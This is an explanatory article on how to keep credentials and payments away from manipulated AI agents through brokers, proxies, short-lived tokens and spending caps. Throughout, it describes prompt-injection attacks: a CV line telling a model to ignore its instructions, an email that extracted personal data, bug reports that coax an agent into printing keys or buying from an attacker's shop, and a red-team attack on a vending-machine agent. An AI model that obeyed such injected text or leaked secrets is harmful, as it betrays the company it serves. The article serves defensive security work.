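# Credential brokering and spending controls for tool-using AI agents

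## Why giving an agent a key or a card is risky

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and makes calls to tools and outside services. It may change a company's code, rent servers, answer customers or order supplies, all by sending requests to computers that belong to someone else. Those computers act only on requests that include proof of permission. For most online services, the proof is a secret string of characters such as an API key (an API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program uses another). For purchases, it is a card number, a digital wallet or an account with money in it. An agent therefore needs credentials, and sometimes a means of payment, or an indirect way of using them.

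Two kinds of safeguard limit the danger. A credential broker is a service outside the agent's reach that holds the secret and uses it on the agent's behalf. Spending controls cap the loss when an agent allowed to make payments makes a mistake or follows an attacker's instructions. A company that has one may still need the other, because they solve different problems.

Our example is a small fictional company that runs one agent. The agent has authority over a code repository on GitHub and a cloud account, where it can start and stop servers. It may also spend up to $500 per purchase and $2,000 a month on software. Its daily work is to fix bugs that customers report, put the repaired program online, and buy or renew tools that the staff ask for.

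### How an agent calls a tool

Suppose a customer reports a bug on the company's GitHub page and an employee asks the agent to deal with it. The language model inside the agent only produces text, so it cannot open the page itself. Ordinary software around the model does that, in a loop. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the steps. The software sends the model the employee's request and a list of tools, each with a name and a description of the inputs it takes. The model replies with a structured block that names a tool and fills in the inputs, for example to read report number 12. The software runs that operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or stops for some other reason.

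Only the software that contacts GitHub needs the GitHub key, not the model, and a careful designer can keep the key there. But the loop also adds every tool result to the conversation, including customers' bug reports, web pages and error messages, and the model processes them alongside the employee's request. If one of these results contains a key, that key enters the conversation too.

A person also may not review each call. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, the model can find and invoke tools automatically. The specification recommends but does not require that a human always be able to refuse a call, and when an agent fixes bugs overnight, nobody is at the keyboard to do so.

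### Keys that work for whoever holds them

Most of the secrets an agent uses are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them. Under the standard definition in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), anyone holding a bearer token can use it in any way that any other holder can, without proving anything further. The program adds the line `Authorization: Bearer <token>` to its request. The server checks the token but not who sent it, so a thief's request looks the same as the owner's.

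Some tokens expire quickly, such as the one-hour sample token in Jones and Hardt, but many keys last far longer. In January 2026, GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, retested a set of leaked credentials that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked.

The secrets are stored in places convenient for programmers and, increasingly, for agents. One is the environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Tool servers on a user's own machine usually communicate through standard input and output, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification recommends that servers using this method take their credentials from the environment. An agent that can run commands on that machine can often print the same variables.

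Keys are also stored in configuration files. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub pages in 2025, and confirmed that 2,117 of them were valid. It partly blames popular setup guides, which often recommend putting the key directly in the file.

A key pasted into an agent's chat can be copied to places nobody intended. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces how the key may pass into the conversation history, execution logs, the agent's long-term memory, the code it writes and the text of error messages. Developers built these systems to store information and retrieve it later. Logs were a known risk long before agents, and Jones and Hardt already advised against putting tokens in web addresses because servers so often log the addresses. On 6,943 machines compromised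 in one malware campaign, GitGuardian counted 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 different secrets, an average of about nine copies of each, so deleting one known copy does little good.

### Prompt injection

A key in the conversation is a greater risk because people outside the company can also steer the agent. They can do this through prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that changes what an agent does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model treats that line as an instruction, although the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

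Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases, called SQL injection, by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database cannot mistake one for the other. David C argues that language models offer no such separation. A model receives one sequence of text and predicts what comes next, whoever wrote each part. Training can make it favour the user's instructions, and markers can label outside material, but neither gives the model a built-in boundary between the two. OpenAI took a similar view in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), calling prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

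The attacks have also become harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers had used against ChatGPT. The email looks like a routine follow-up about a restructuring, but partway through it says that the assistant is fully authorised to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time in testing. Such a message contains few suspicious phrases for a filter to detect.

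Models have since improved a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections and then used to harden its own models. The attacker succeeded in 84% of a set of test scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest OpenAI model when the work came out in July 2026, failed on only 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections. But attacks on a company's agent arrive through bug reports and web pages, and according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often than direct ones. An attacker can also easily try many times, and a company may well run its agent on an older or cheaper model.

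### The confused deputy

The effect of an injected instruction depends on the authority of the agent that follows it. The general problem is named after Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. A customer could name a file for the compiler's debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for the debugging notes. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

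Nobody stole a password, and each component followed its rules. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own and the customer's, and could not state which one it was using for which file. Checking file names did not help much, because the compiler would have needed a list of every sensitive file, and some customers might have had good reason to write in that directory. Hardy proposed using capabilities. A capability is a permission for a defined set of actions, which the holder can use but not widen. Instead of just naming a file, the customer would give the compiler the right to write to it, which a customer without that right could not do.

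An agent is in the compiler's position, with the further handicap that it processes a stranger's words in the same conversation as an employee's. A stranger who files a bug report has no right to delete the company's code or spend its money, but the agent reading the report has the right to do both. Hardy could separate the compiler's two authorities by redesigning the system around it, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that the safeguards have to sit outside them, in ordinary code that constrains what the system can do.

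### Extraction and misuse

This can go wrong in two ways. The first is extraction, in which an attacker obtains the secret or something that works like it. For example, a bug report might ask the agent to include its environment variables in its public reply, "to help reproduce the problem". If the agent complies, it publishes the GitHub token. The attacker can then use the token for as long as it remains valid, from another computer where the company's rules for its agent don't apply.

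Misuse occurs when an agent uses valid authority to do something the user did not want, and it can happen without the secret leaking. Suppose the bug report instead describes a fix that requires a $480 software library from a particular shop. The agent buys it. The library is worthless and the attacker owns the shop, but the card number has not leaked and the price is under the $500 limit.

*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on extraction. A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that gives an agent a new ability, such as posting to a social network. The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a large public marketplace. A keyword search found mentions of credentials in 8,679, and closer analysis of the text and code narrowed these to 3,156 in which a secret might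 flow somewhere unsafe. The researchers ran each of those in an isolated container with uniquely marked fake keys. They tested each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with an injected instruction in the material it read, such as an instruction on a web page to output the agent's API key. Three of the researchers then reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously, to separate leaks from legitimate logins.

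The researchers confirmed leaks in 520 skills, which was 3.1% of the sample and about 6% of the skills that mentioned credentials. Of these, 83 were malicious and the other 437 were careless. The most common cause was printed output, which leaked keys in 394 skills. Programmers often have a script print its values during testing and forget to remove that line. This usually does little harm on an ordinary computer, but an agent's software captures whatever the script prints and adds it to the model's conversation, where an attacker can request the key through an injected instruction. Keys were also exposed in files in 97 skills, sometimes because they were written into the source code, and 68 skills sent keys directly to an attacker, including one that advertised weather forecasts. Some skills leaked keys in more than one way, so these counts overlap.

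This study counts any exposure that a skill's stated purpose does not require as a leak, so the 3.1% does not measure how many skills had a key stolen. For most of the 394, someone would still have had to get the key out of the conversation. It is somewhat unclear how hard that is, because Chen and colleagues describe 466 of the 520 skills as leaking during normal execution, but their classification puts 237 in a group that behaved normally until it encountered injected text. The sample comes from one marketplace, and the true rate may be higher because the code analysis could miss a key that a script first copied into another variable. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) found privacy leakage risks in 12.4% of MCP servers (1,317 of 10,655), but it counts private data of all kinds.

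An agent can be misused even if no secret leaks, as OpenAI showed with an agent that runs a vending machine in its office. OpenAI let its automated attacker practise on a simulated copy, then used it against the real one. The attacker got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The machine had a minimum price, but at $0.50 it provided almost no protection.

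Hiding the secret from the agent protects against extraction but not misuse. An agent that never holds a reusable key, or holds only a short-lived substitute, has nothing lasting to print, log or send. But a broker will attach the real token to a harmful request as readily as to a useful one. Kenney and colleagues, who work for a company that makes such a broker, scored the threats out of 25 before and after installing it. The risk of sending a credential to the wrong site fell from 20 to 4, while the risk from a connection with too much authority fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements, not measurements, but the pattern is what one would expect.

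Misuse calls for limits on what the agent may do and spend. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds. The employer assumes that some customers will lie successfully, so a separate system caps the refunds. Limits on a card or wallet do the same for an agent. If the fictional company's limits hold, an attacker who controls every purchase can take up to $2,000 a month, whether in four payments of $500 or forty of $50. Neither purchase limit counts spending on cloud servers, which the provider bills separately, unless the company arranges it.

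## Choosing whether the agent ever holds a token

A company that installs a credential broker must decide what, if anything, the broker gives the agent. The broker can make every call itself, create a temporary token so the agent can call the service directly, or hand over the real key and cancel it afterwards. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes and compares all three designs.

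CB4A is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. It is one person's proposal and has no official standing. It was still at its first version in July 2026, when *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) surveyed related proposals. It was due to expire on 30 September, and no newer version appears to have replaced it by early December.

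### Three ways to make the same call

Suppose the agent needs to read bug report 12 in the company's GitHub repository.

If the broker works as a proxy, the agent sends its request to the broker along with a session token that identifies the agent. The broker checks the session token, attaches the real GitHub credential and forwards the request. GitHub replies to the broker, which passes the reply to the agent. The credential travels only between the broker and GitHub.

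If the broker mints tokens, the agent asks it for one, stating the service, the purpose and how long it needs access. If the company's policy allows the request, the broker uses its long-lived credential to obtain a short-lived, narrower one from GitHub and gives that to the agent. The agent then requests report 12 directly from GitHub, and can keep making calls without the broker until the token expires. The big platforms all issue such tokens in some form. Amazon's AWS creates temporary keys through an operation called AssumeRole, Google Cloud creates short-lived tokens for a service account, and GitHub issues "installation tokens" to a registered app.

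Hartman's last resort, for services that offer only permanent keys, is to have the broker give the agent the real key. The agent calls the service directly, and the broker asks the service to revoke the key when the task ends or the time runs out. Hartman advises against this for anything new. It seems unnecessary even for existing systems, because elsewhere the draft has the broker act as a proxy for services that cannot issue short-lived tokens.

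| | Broker makes the call | Broker mints a token | Broker hands over the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | A session token for the broker | A temporary credential for the service | The real key |
| Added delay | An extra network hop on every call | One exchange per token | Little or none |
| Compatible services | Any whose requests the broker can handle | Those that issue short-lived tokens | Those that let a program revoke keys |
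| If the broker fails | Calls stop | Calls stop when the current token expires | Calls continue, and the key may stay valid |

Two entries in this table are less favorable than Hartman's. Hartman lists minting as having no single point of failure, but the agent cannot get a new token while the broker is down, so a long outage stops it too. Hartman also lists the handover as working with any service, but it would work badly with one where an employee has to log in and click a button to cancel a key.

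Hartman gives no measurements of the proxy's delay. An agent usually waits much longer for its model to produce text than for one more network hop, so the delay probably matters most when an agent moves large files or thousands of agents share a broker.

### The disagreement over minting

Hartman recommends minting short-lived tokens wherever the service supports it, because the broker has less to do and cannot become a bottleneck, cloud providers already issue such tokens on a huge scale, and a leaked token soon stops working. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* gives the example of an agent that reads performance figures from AWS, queries a database, opens a ticket and messages staff. The broker gives it a read-only AWS token that lasts 60 seconds. An attacker who compromises the agent at that moment gets only that token and cannot move on to the database, because no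 credential for it exists yet.

This holds for a thief who copies the token and has no further contact with the agent. But an attacker who still controls the agent through injected text can have it request the database token next, and the broker approves low-risk requests automatically. Hartman's own list of threats includes a compromised agent that shapes its requests to get automatic approval.

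Posta, in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, calls Hartman's recommendation backward for most large companies. Posta works on agentgateway, an open-source gateway with a commercial version built on the proxy design, and so has an interest in promoting that design, but the argument is good. A short-lived token is still a reusable secret, and it sits in the memory of a program that the company has already decided not to trust with such secrets. Even without an attack, the agent might hand over the token because another program requested it and that seemed the quickest way to finish the job. The proxy also processes every request and response, so it can log or block each one.

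Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* lists Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain among the companies that attach credentials outside the agent's environment. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that lets the agent refer to each secret by a placeholder name and fills in the real value only after authorising the call. A tool on the agent's machine that bypasses the gateway therefore has no secret to use.

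Posta slightly exaggerates in claiming that nothing on the agent's side is worth stealing. The agent still holds its session token, and a thief who copied the token and could reach the broker from outside might make calls through the broker as the agent does. The company can at least prevent this itself, for example by having the broker accept connections only from the agent's machine.

Under either design the broker keeps the long-lived credentials, which makes it an attractive target. Both authors cite the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a gateway that many companies use to hold their keys for AI services. Attackers planted code in its packages to steal credentials from any machine running them, and Hartman puts the number of affected corporate identities at about 500,000. A breach may do even more damage if the proxy serves many employees. Before the proxy can act as someone on GitHub or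 Slack, that person must log in and consent, and the proxy then stores the resulting token in a database with everyone else's.

### Tokens that need a second secret

Hartman addresses token theft with sender-constrained tokens, which work only for a sender who also has a particular private key. The usual method is DPoP, an internet standard defined in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023). It uses a pair of linked keys. The private key makes signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them but cannot make new ones.

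1. The agent's software creates a key pair and asks for a token. With the request it sends a proof, a short signed document that contains the public key, the time, a unique identifier, and the method and address of the request.
2. The server that issues tokens checks the proof and ties the new token to the public key, for example by writing a fingerprint of the key into the token.
3. For every later call, the agent's software signs a new proof and includes a fingerprint of the token in it.
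4. The service checks the signature, the time, the method and the address. It also checks that the proof matches this token and that the token is tied to this key. If anything is wrong, it refuses the request.

Someone who finds only the token in a log cannot sign a proof. A thief who also copied a proof could use it only briefly and for the same method and address. A carefully implemented service also records each proof's identifier and rejects repeats.

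All this depends on the service doing the checks. According to Posta, GitHub's personal access tokens, API keys and the great majority of tokens for online business software have no such check. Fett and colleagues expect that a service unaware of DPoP would most likely accept the token as an ordinary bearer token, so a company could implement DPoP correctly and gain nothing. *OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer and Parecki, 2026) proposes another way to tie tokens to keys, but services would have to adopt that too.

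The two sides differ less than they seem to. Hartman leaves DPoP out of the simplest version of CB4A. In the fuller version, a service that cannot check DPoP proofs sits behind a proxy, which checks the proof and then attaches the real credential. Hartman lists GitHub among the services suited to minting, but if GitHub does not check proofs, the fuller design would still send calls to it through the proxy.

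DPoP may be most useful between the agent and the broker, where the company controls both ends. In Sweeney's protocol, the agent's token is tied to its key and works only at a server that makes the real call with a stored credential. Someone who copies the token without the key cannot use it even at that server, and GitHub doesn't need to change anything. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes building and attacking a similar broker, which ties each short-lived token to the identity of the running program and checks every tool call. The token is useless elsewhere, but a hijacked agent can still do everything its token permits.

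### When the agent holding the key is manipulated

DPoP does not prevent an agent from misusing its own token. If a bug report leads the agent to delete a branch of the company's code, the agent's software signs a proof, as it does for every call, and the service receives a valid token and a valid proof.

The signature covers the request's method and address, but Fett and colleagues left out the body to keep DPoP simple. When an agent asks for new servers, the number and size may well be in the body. Encryption protects these details on the way to the service, but a manipulated agent can set them to anything before it sends the request.

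An attacker who can run code beside the agent may be able to copy the private key along with the token, which defeats DPoP. Even if the key cannot leave the machine, the attacker can use it to sign requests while the agent is online. The attacker can also sign proofs dated in the future and use them from another computer until the token expires. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that the service recently supplied.

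### Keys held in hardware

In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) proposes keeping the private key in secure hardware, such as a laptop's security chip. The design is based on passkeys, which replace passwords with a separate key for each website. The device holds the keys, and the browser identifies the site requesting a login.

A program called the authenticator runs separately from the agent, with different privileges, and controls the hardware. To set up access to a service, it creates a key pair for that service alone. An employee then uses their own passkey to sign a statement of what the agent may do there and until when. When the agent later tries to act, the service sends a random challenge. The authenticator checks the action against the signed statement and signs the challenge, and the service issues a short-lived token tied to the hardware key through DPoP. The software that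 launched the agent reads the service's address from the live connection and gives it to the authenticator, so the model cannot choose it. If a web page misdirects the agent to a fake GitHub site, the authenticator has no key for that address and cannot sign the challenge.

Ganesan also defines four levels of assurance, so that a service can set rules without knowing every kind of chip. At level 0, ordinary software holds the key. Level 1 adds the operating system's key store or a cloud platform's identity system. At level 2, dedicated hardware holds the key, and at level 3 the hardware also isolates the agent's code. A service might require level 2 and a person's approval before an agent can publish a software package.

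The hardware stops anyone from copying the key, but a manipulated agent can still request signatures for anything on the permitted list. Ganesan analyzes a 2025 attack in which a malicious report in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. He expects the design to have "contained" this attack rather than "blocked" it, because the signed statement would restrict the agent to named repositories. If one of those were private, its contents could presumably still leak. The design should do better against another 2025 attack, in which malicious packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, because there would be no keys on disk.

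These are predictions about a design that Ganesan has not yet fully built. Most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program asked for a signature, so the authenticator relies on a software check that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat. Many services are also far from supporting the design. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on permanent keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, the framework on which DPoP is built. For services that support none of the newer methods, the authenticator would get an ordinary token through a broker and keep it away from the model, much as the proxy does.

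### What a short lifetime is worth

Where a stolen token works as a bearer token, its lifetime limits the number of calls a thief can make. The maximum is the request rate multiplied by the time remaining. Suppose that the thief gets the token as soon as the broker creates it and can make ten calls a second:

- A 60-second token allows 600 calls.
- A one-hour token allows 36,000.
- A token with no expiry allows 864,000 a day, or about 26 million in 30 days, until somebody revokes it.

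A service may lower these totals by limiting the request rate. Replacing a permanent key with a one-hour token is clearly worthwhile, especially since so many leaked keys still work years later. Shortening the token's life from an hour to a minute cuts the number of calls by a factor of 60 but may reduce the damage far less, because one call can delete a repository. With a cloud token, each of the 600 calls might start a server that keeps running and costing money after the token expires.

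The company also cannot always choose a token's lifetime. GitHub sets its installation tokens to expire after one hour. The tool fnox, which fetches these tokens, accepts a shorter duration in its settings, but its manual, *GitHub App*, explains that the setting has no effect. A developer who enters 15 minutes without reading the note could easily believe that the token lasts 15 minutes. Hartman's 60-second AWS token is only an illustration, and the company should check the provider's minimum before relying on a lifetime that short.

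### Revocation and how it fails

Revocation cancels a credential before it expires. If an employee notices the theft after five minutes and cancels the one-hour token, the thief can make 3,000 calls instead of 36,000, provided the cancellation takes effect immediately.

Revoking a token often does not take effect immediately. A service may save time by caching the result of an earlier validity check, and a network fault may delay notice of the revocation. Hartman concludes that some delay will always remain when an agent uses minted tokens directly with such services, and relies mainly on very short token lifetimes. If the broker has given the agent a permanent key and the request to revoke it fails, the key stays valid indefinitely.

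A connection can also stay open after the token used to open it is revoked. Netwrix's *Threat Lab Quarterly August 2026* describes research in which Jenko Hwong and Chris Ryan found this happening in the browser-based command-line sessions that AWS, Microsoft and Google offer. An employee who revokes a stolen token might reasonably think the attack is over while the attacker can still run commands.

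A proxy makes revocation easier because every call has to pass through it. Sweeney's draft requires the server to cancel a token within one second and its derived tokens within five. At ten calls a second, a thief could make at most 10 more calls with the original token and 50 with a derived one. These are proposed requirements, not measured results, but a company could plausibly meet them because its own server decides whether to make each call and doesn't have to wait for GitHub to act.

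Cancelling one token achieves little if the agent is still under an attacker's influence and can ask for another, so the company also has to block the agent at the broker. If the attacker may have broken into the broker, the company must also replace the long-lived credentials stored there, and it again depends on each service to do so.

### A rule for the example company

The fictional company should use the proxy by default. It has a single agent, which fixes bugs overnight and can wait if the broker goes down. Hartman's strongest objection, that a proxy becomes a bottleneck, applies to businesses with a great many agents. The agent should receive a minted token only if the call cannot reasonably go through the broker and the company could accept a thief doing everything the token permits until it expires. The agent should never receive a permanent key.

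For GitHub, the broker should therefore create the installation token and keep it. The token lasts an hour and GitHub accepts it as a bearer token, so a thief who found a copy in the agent's conversation could make 36,000 calls with it. The broker should ask for a token that covers only the company's one repository and only the permissions needed to fix bugs. It has to specify both, because by default the token covers every repository and permission the app has.

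For the cloud account, the choice depends on the task. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) explains that a cloud provider's own permission system can typically restrict the action, the resource and the duration, but not always the details of a request. Downloading large server logs might justify a minted token with read-only access and the shortest lifetime the provider allows, as long as the logs contain nothing sensitive. Requests to start or stop servers should go through the broker, which can check the size and number of new servers before it makes the call if the provider cannot limit them.

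## Building the broker's request path

The company has chosen a proxy for its GitHub calls. Suppose the agent has fixed the bug in report 12 and needs to post a comment telling the customer. It sends a request to `api.github.com` with the comment in the body. The broker has to add the GitHub token to that request before forwarding it, without showing the token to the agent or sending it to anyone other than GitHub.

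### From the agent to GitHub and back

The broker first identifies the caller. A manipulated agent can write any name into a request, so the broker needs evidence that the agent does not control. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that runs on the agent's machine and queries the operating system to find out which process opened the connection. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a proxy for agents that run in sandboxes, which are isolated environments for untrusted code. The platform gives each sandbox an ID, and the proxy can use that ID to choose the credential.

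The broker then checks the destination and attaches a secret only to requests going to the secret's own service, a rule called origin binding. The company might bind its GitHub token only to `api.github.com`. OpenAI requires exact host names for the credentials it stores for agents, and its proxy supplies them only over encrypted connections. The rules in Anthropic's *Credentials* also allow wildcards such as `*.example.com`. Wildcards need care because a cloud provider's domain may include addresses controlled by other customers, one of whom could be the attacker. Anthropic also has an "unrestricted" setting, which leaves the sandbox's network policy as the only limit on where the secret can go. Redirects can also send a secret to the wrong site, so if GitHub redirects a request to another site, the broker should return the redirect to the agent instead of following it with the token attached.

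Next, the broker rejects any authorisation header that the agent supplied. The agent is not supposed to have a credential, but an attacker could put their own GitHub token in a bug report and ask the agent to use it to upload the company's code to the attacker's repository. The request would go to the real GitHub, so the destination check would not stop it. CapSeal refuses such headers. The firewall around Vercel's sandboxes can replace them with its own, which should work equally well if the rule covers every request to that host.

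Only then does the broker attach the secret and forward the call, which looks to GitHub like any other authenticated request.

The broker also needs to check the reply, because some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages and others issue new tokens. It can search the reply for the secret it used and remove it, but it can't recognise a token it has never seen. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* says that its own system changes only outgoing requests. If a program in the sandbox uses a stored secret to log in to a service that returns a session token, the sandbox receives the full token. Anthropic advises customers to log in themselves and store the resulting token. A company that builds its own broker can have the broker do the logins, and can block the agent from the addresses that issue tokens.

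Finally, the broker logs the request. In Hartman's draft, each entry includes the agent's identity, the service and action, the permissions, the decision, who approved it and a fingerprint of the request. The log must never contain the secret. If the broker writes its entry only after the call, a crash between the two could leave a comment on GitHub with no record of it. It is safer to write one entry before the call and another with the result.

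### Three ways for an agent to make a request

With Agent Vault, Infisical's open-source broker, the agent puts a placeholder, `__github_token__`, where the real token would go. The `HTTPS_PROXY` setting directs the agent's web traffic to the broker, which identifies the agent, finds the rule for `api.github.com`, decrypts the real token and swaps it in. Infisical prefers this design because existing command-line tools work unchanged and the broker doesn't need to handle each service's authentication method separately.

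Web traffic is normally encrypted all the way to the service, so the broker has to decrypt it before it can swap anything. To do this, the broker presents its own certificate, which the agent's machine has to trust. Cloudflare creates a separate temporary certificate authority for each sandbox and keeps the private key outside the sandbox. The broker can read everything the agent sends in the traffic it decrypts, including customers' data.

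Origin binding does not make every swap safe. Suppose a bug report leads the agent to include `__github_token__` in its public comment. The comment goes to `api.github.com`, where the token is allowed to go, so a broker that replaces the placeholder anywhere in the request would publish the real token on GitHub. Docker's *Credentials* describes an option that replaces a placeholder wherever it appears in traffic to the chosen domain, and Anthropic's system replaces it in both headers and body by default. Anthropic recommends the header-only setting for most services, and the company should use it for GitHub.

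A simple text swap also fails for some common tools. Git often joins its GitHub token to a user name and encodes the result, so a search for the placeholder finds nothing. The proxy in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, decodes the header, swaps in the real token and encodes it again, according to NVIDIA's *Providers*. Requests to Amazon's cloud are harder to handle because the program has to compute a signature from the secret key, and a signature computed from a placeholder is wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell customers not to use placeholders for signed requests, but NVIDIA's proxy can sign the request again with the real key.

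A named connector avoids the swap because the agent chooses an operation from a list and fills in its inputs, and other software builds the request. OpenAI's documentation gives the example of a GitHub connector with two permitted tools, `search_issues` and `issue_read`. OpenAI attaches the token when it connects to the configured server, so the agent controls neither the address nor the headers. An agent with only those two tools could read report 12 but not comment on it. However, somebody has to build a connector for each service, and ordinary commands such as `git push` do not go through the connector.

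CapSeal goes further and checks each call field by field. The agent opens a session and asks for a capability, stating which stored secret it needs and how it will use that secret. In the paper's example, the agent asks to send POST requests to one path at `api.example.com`, with a body that fits a named template. The policy engine can grant the request, refuse it or require extra approval. If the engine grants the request, the agent gets a handle that refers to the permission but contains no secret. The agent sends this handle with the contents of each call. The broker checks the method, host, path, size and headers, then compares the body with the template.

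Jin and colleagues are unclear about whether the body check comes before or after the broker inserts the credential. One passage seems to put it after, but in another a failed check ends the request before any use of the credential. A builder should follow the second passage.

A template for the company's comment could allow only one text field of limited length. That would stop the agent from adding extra instructions for GitHub to the request, but not from posting a foolish comment. Someone must write and maintain a template for every operation, so the company could reasonably use templates for a few sensitive requests, such as starting servers, and placeholders for tools it cannot change.

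### Sessions, replays and SSH in CapSeal

A CapSeal handle works only in the session and on the connection the broker issued it for, so an attacker who finds one in a log can't use it from another process.

An attacker might also copy a valid request and send it again. If the request starts a server, a hundred copies could start a hundred servers. CapSeal therefore requires each call to include a sequence number higher than the last one, a random value that the broker has not seen before, and the time in milliseconds. The broker refuses calls that are repeated or too old, and any call made after the handle expires or reaches its quota. A manipulated agent inside the session can still make new calls with fresh numbers, so the quota is a more important defense against the agent than the replay check.

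CapSeal treats SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote server and run commands, differently from web requests. An SSH user proves their identity by signing a login challenge with a private key. A helper program can hold the key and sign for other programs through a socket, a local communication channel. Giving the agent access to this socket would keep the key secret, but the signature covers only the login, not the commands that follow. The agent could log in to any server that accepts the key and do whatever the account allows. If someone forwarded the socket to a remote machine, programs there could request signatures too.

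Jin and colleagues consider limits on such a socket too hard to enforce, so CapSeal's broker opens the connection and runs the command itself. It checks the server, the user name, the beginning of the command and the number of arguments, forbids forwarding and caps the length of the output. It also compares the server's key with one recorded in the capability, so that an attacker cannot substitute another machine with the same name. But the agent proposes these limits, including the server's key, in its request, so the policy must compare them with the company's own list. Otherwise, a manipulated agent could ask for a capability that names the attacker's server.

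This makes some existing tools harder to use, and any workflow that relies on forwarding the socket has to change. Jin and colleagues accept this in exchange for a clearer boundary.

### What deployed brokers cover

Several companies now sell or publish brokers of this kind, but the traffic they cover differs.

The first version of Anthropic's hosted agents ran the model's code in the same container as the credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that an injected instruction then only had to get Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic considered giving the agent narrower tokens, but decided that this relied on guesses about what an increasingly capable model could not do with them, so it moved the credentials out of the container instead. A proxy now adds the stored tokens to MCP calls. For Git, the system uses a token to copy the repository when it creates the sandbox,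 then sets up the copy so that Git can push and pull without the agent handling the token. Anthropic does not explain how that setup hides the token, which matters to any company copying the idea because a common way of adding a token to a Git remote writes it in plain text to a file that the agent can read.

Anthropic later added placeholders for command-line tools. Its *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists the Notion and Sentry tools among those that work with the placeholders.

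NVIDIA's documents agree on how OpenShell handles credentials for calls to the language model but conflict on credentials for other services. For model calls, a router outside the sandbox removes any credential the agent supplies and inserts the real one, according to *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level*. For other services, according to *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents*, last updated in March 2026, the agent receives credentials as environment variables, which suggests that the real keys are inside the sandbox. According to the *Providers* documentation, those variables contain only placeholders. A user can check which is true of a particular installation by storing a fake key and printing the variable from inside the sandbox.

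OpenShell's origin binding also seems to be newer than its placeholders. NVIDIA's *Providers v2* listed it as future work. Without it, any site the network policy allowed could have received the real key if the agent sent that site the placeholder. According to the *Providers* documentation, the proxy checks separately that the network policy allows the program and the destination, and that the credential's own settings include the host, port and path. If the second check fails, the proxy refuses the request and records a security finding that contains neither the secret nor the placeholder.

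LangChain's version can restrict a GitHub token to particular paths, such as `/repos/*` (Loganathan, 2026, *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*). Vercel's firewall can match the method and query as well as the path, according to the company's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*.

| Broker | How the secret reaches the request | Traffic that can receive it |
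|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A proxy adds it to MCP calls or swaps a placeholder; Git has its own setup | MCP calls, Git, and web requests that send the secret unchanged in a header or body |
| Cloudflare | Code written by the customer adds a header for each host | HTTP and HTTPS requests |
| Vercel | A firewall adds or replaces headers | HTTPS requests to matching domains |
| LangChain, from Loganathan | A proxy adds headers, or gets them from the customer's login service | Requests to matching hosts and paths |
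| NVIDIA | A proxy swaps placeholders; a separate router handles model calls | HTTP requests the proxy can read, with the body only if the customer enables it |

None of these methods would supply a password to a database that uses its own protocol instead of HTTP. The company would need a separate broker for that, or a tool outside the sandbox that runs approved queries.

### Closing the direct routes

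A setting like `HTTPS_PROXY` doesn't force programs to use the broker. Infisical's *Agent Proxy* describes a second Infisical broker that works with any program that respects an HTTP proxy. But some programs ignore the setting, and an agent that can run commands may be able to remove it. Loganathan gives this as the reason LangChain enforces its proxy in the network.

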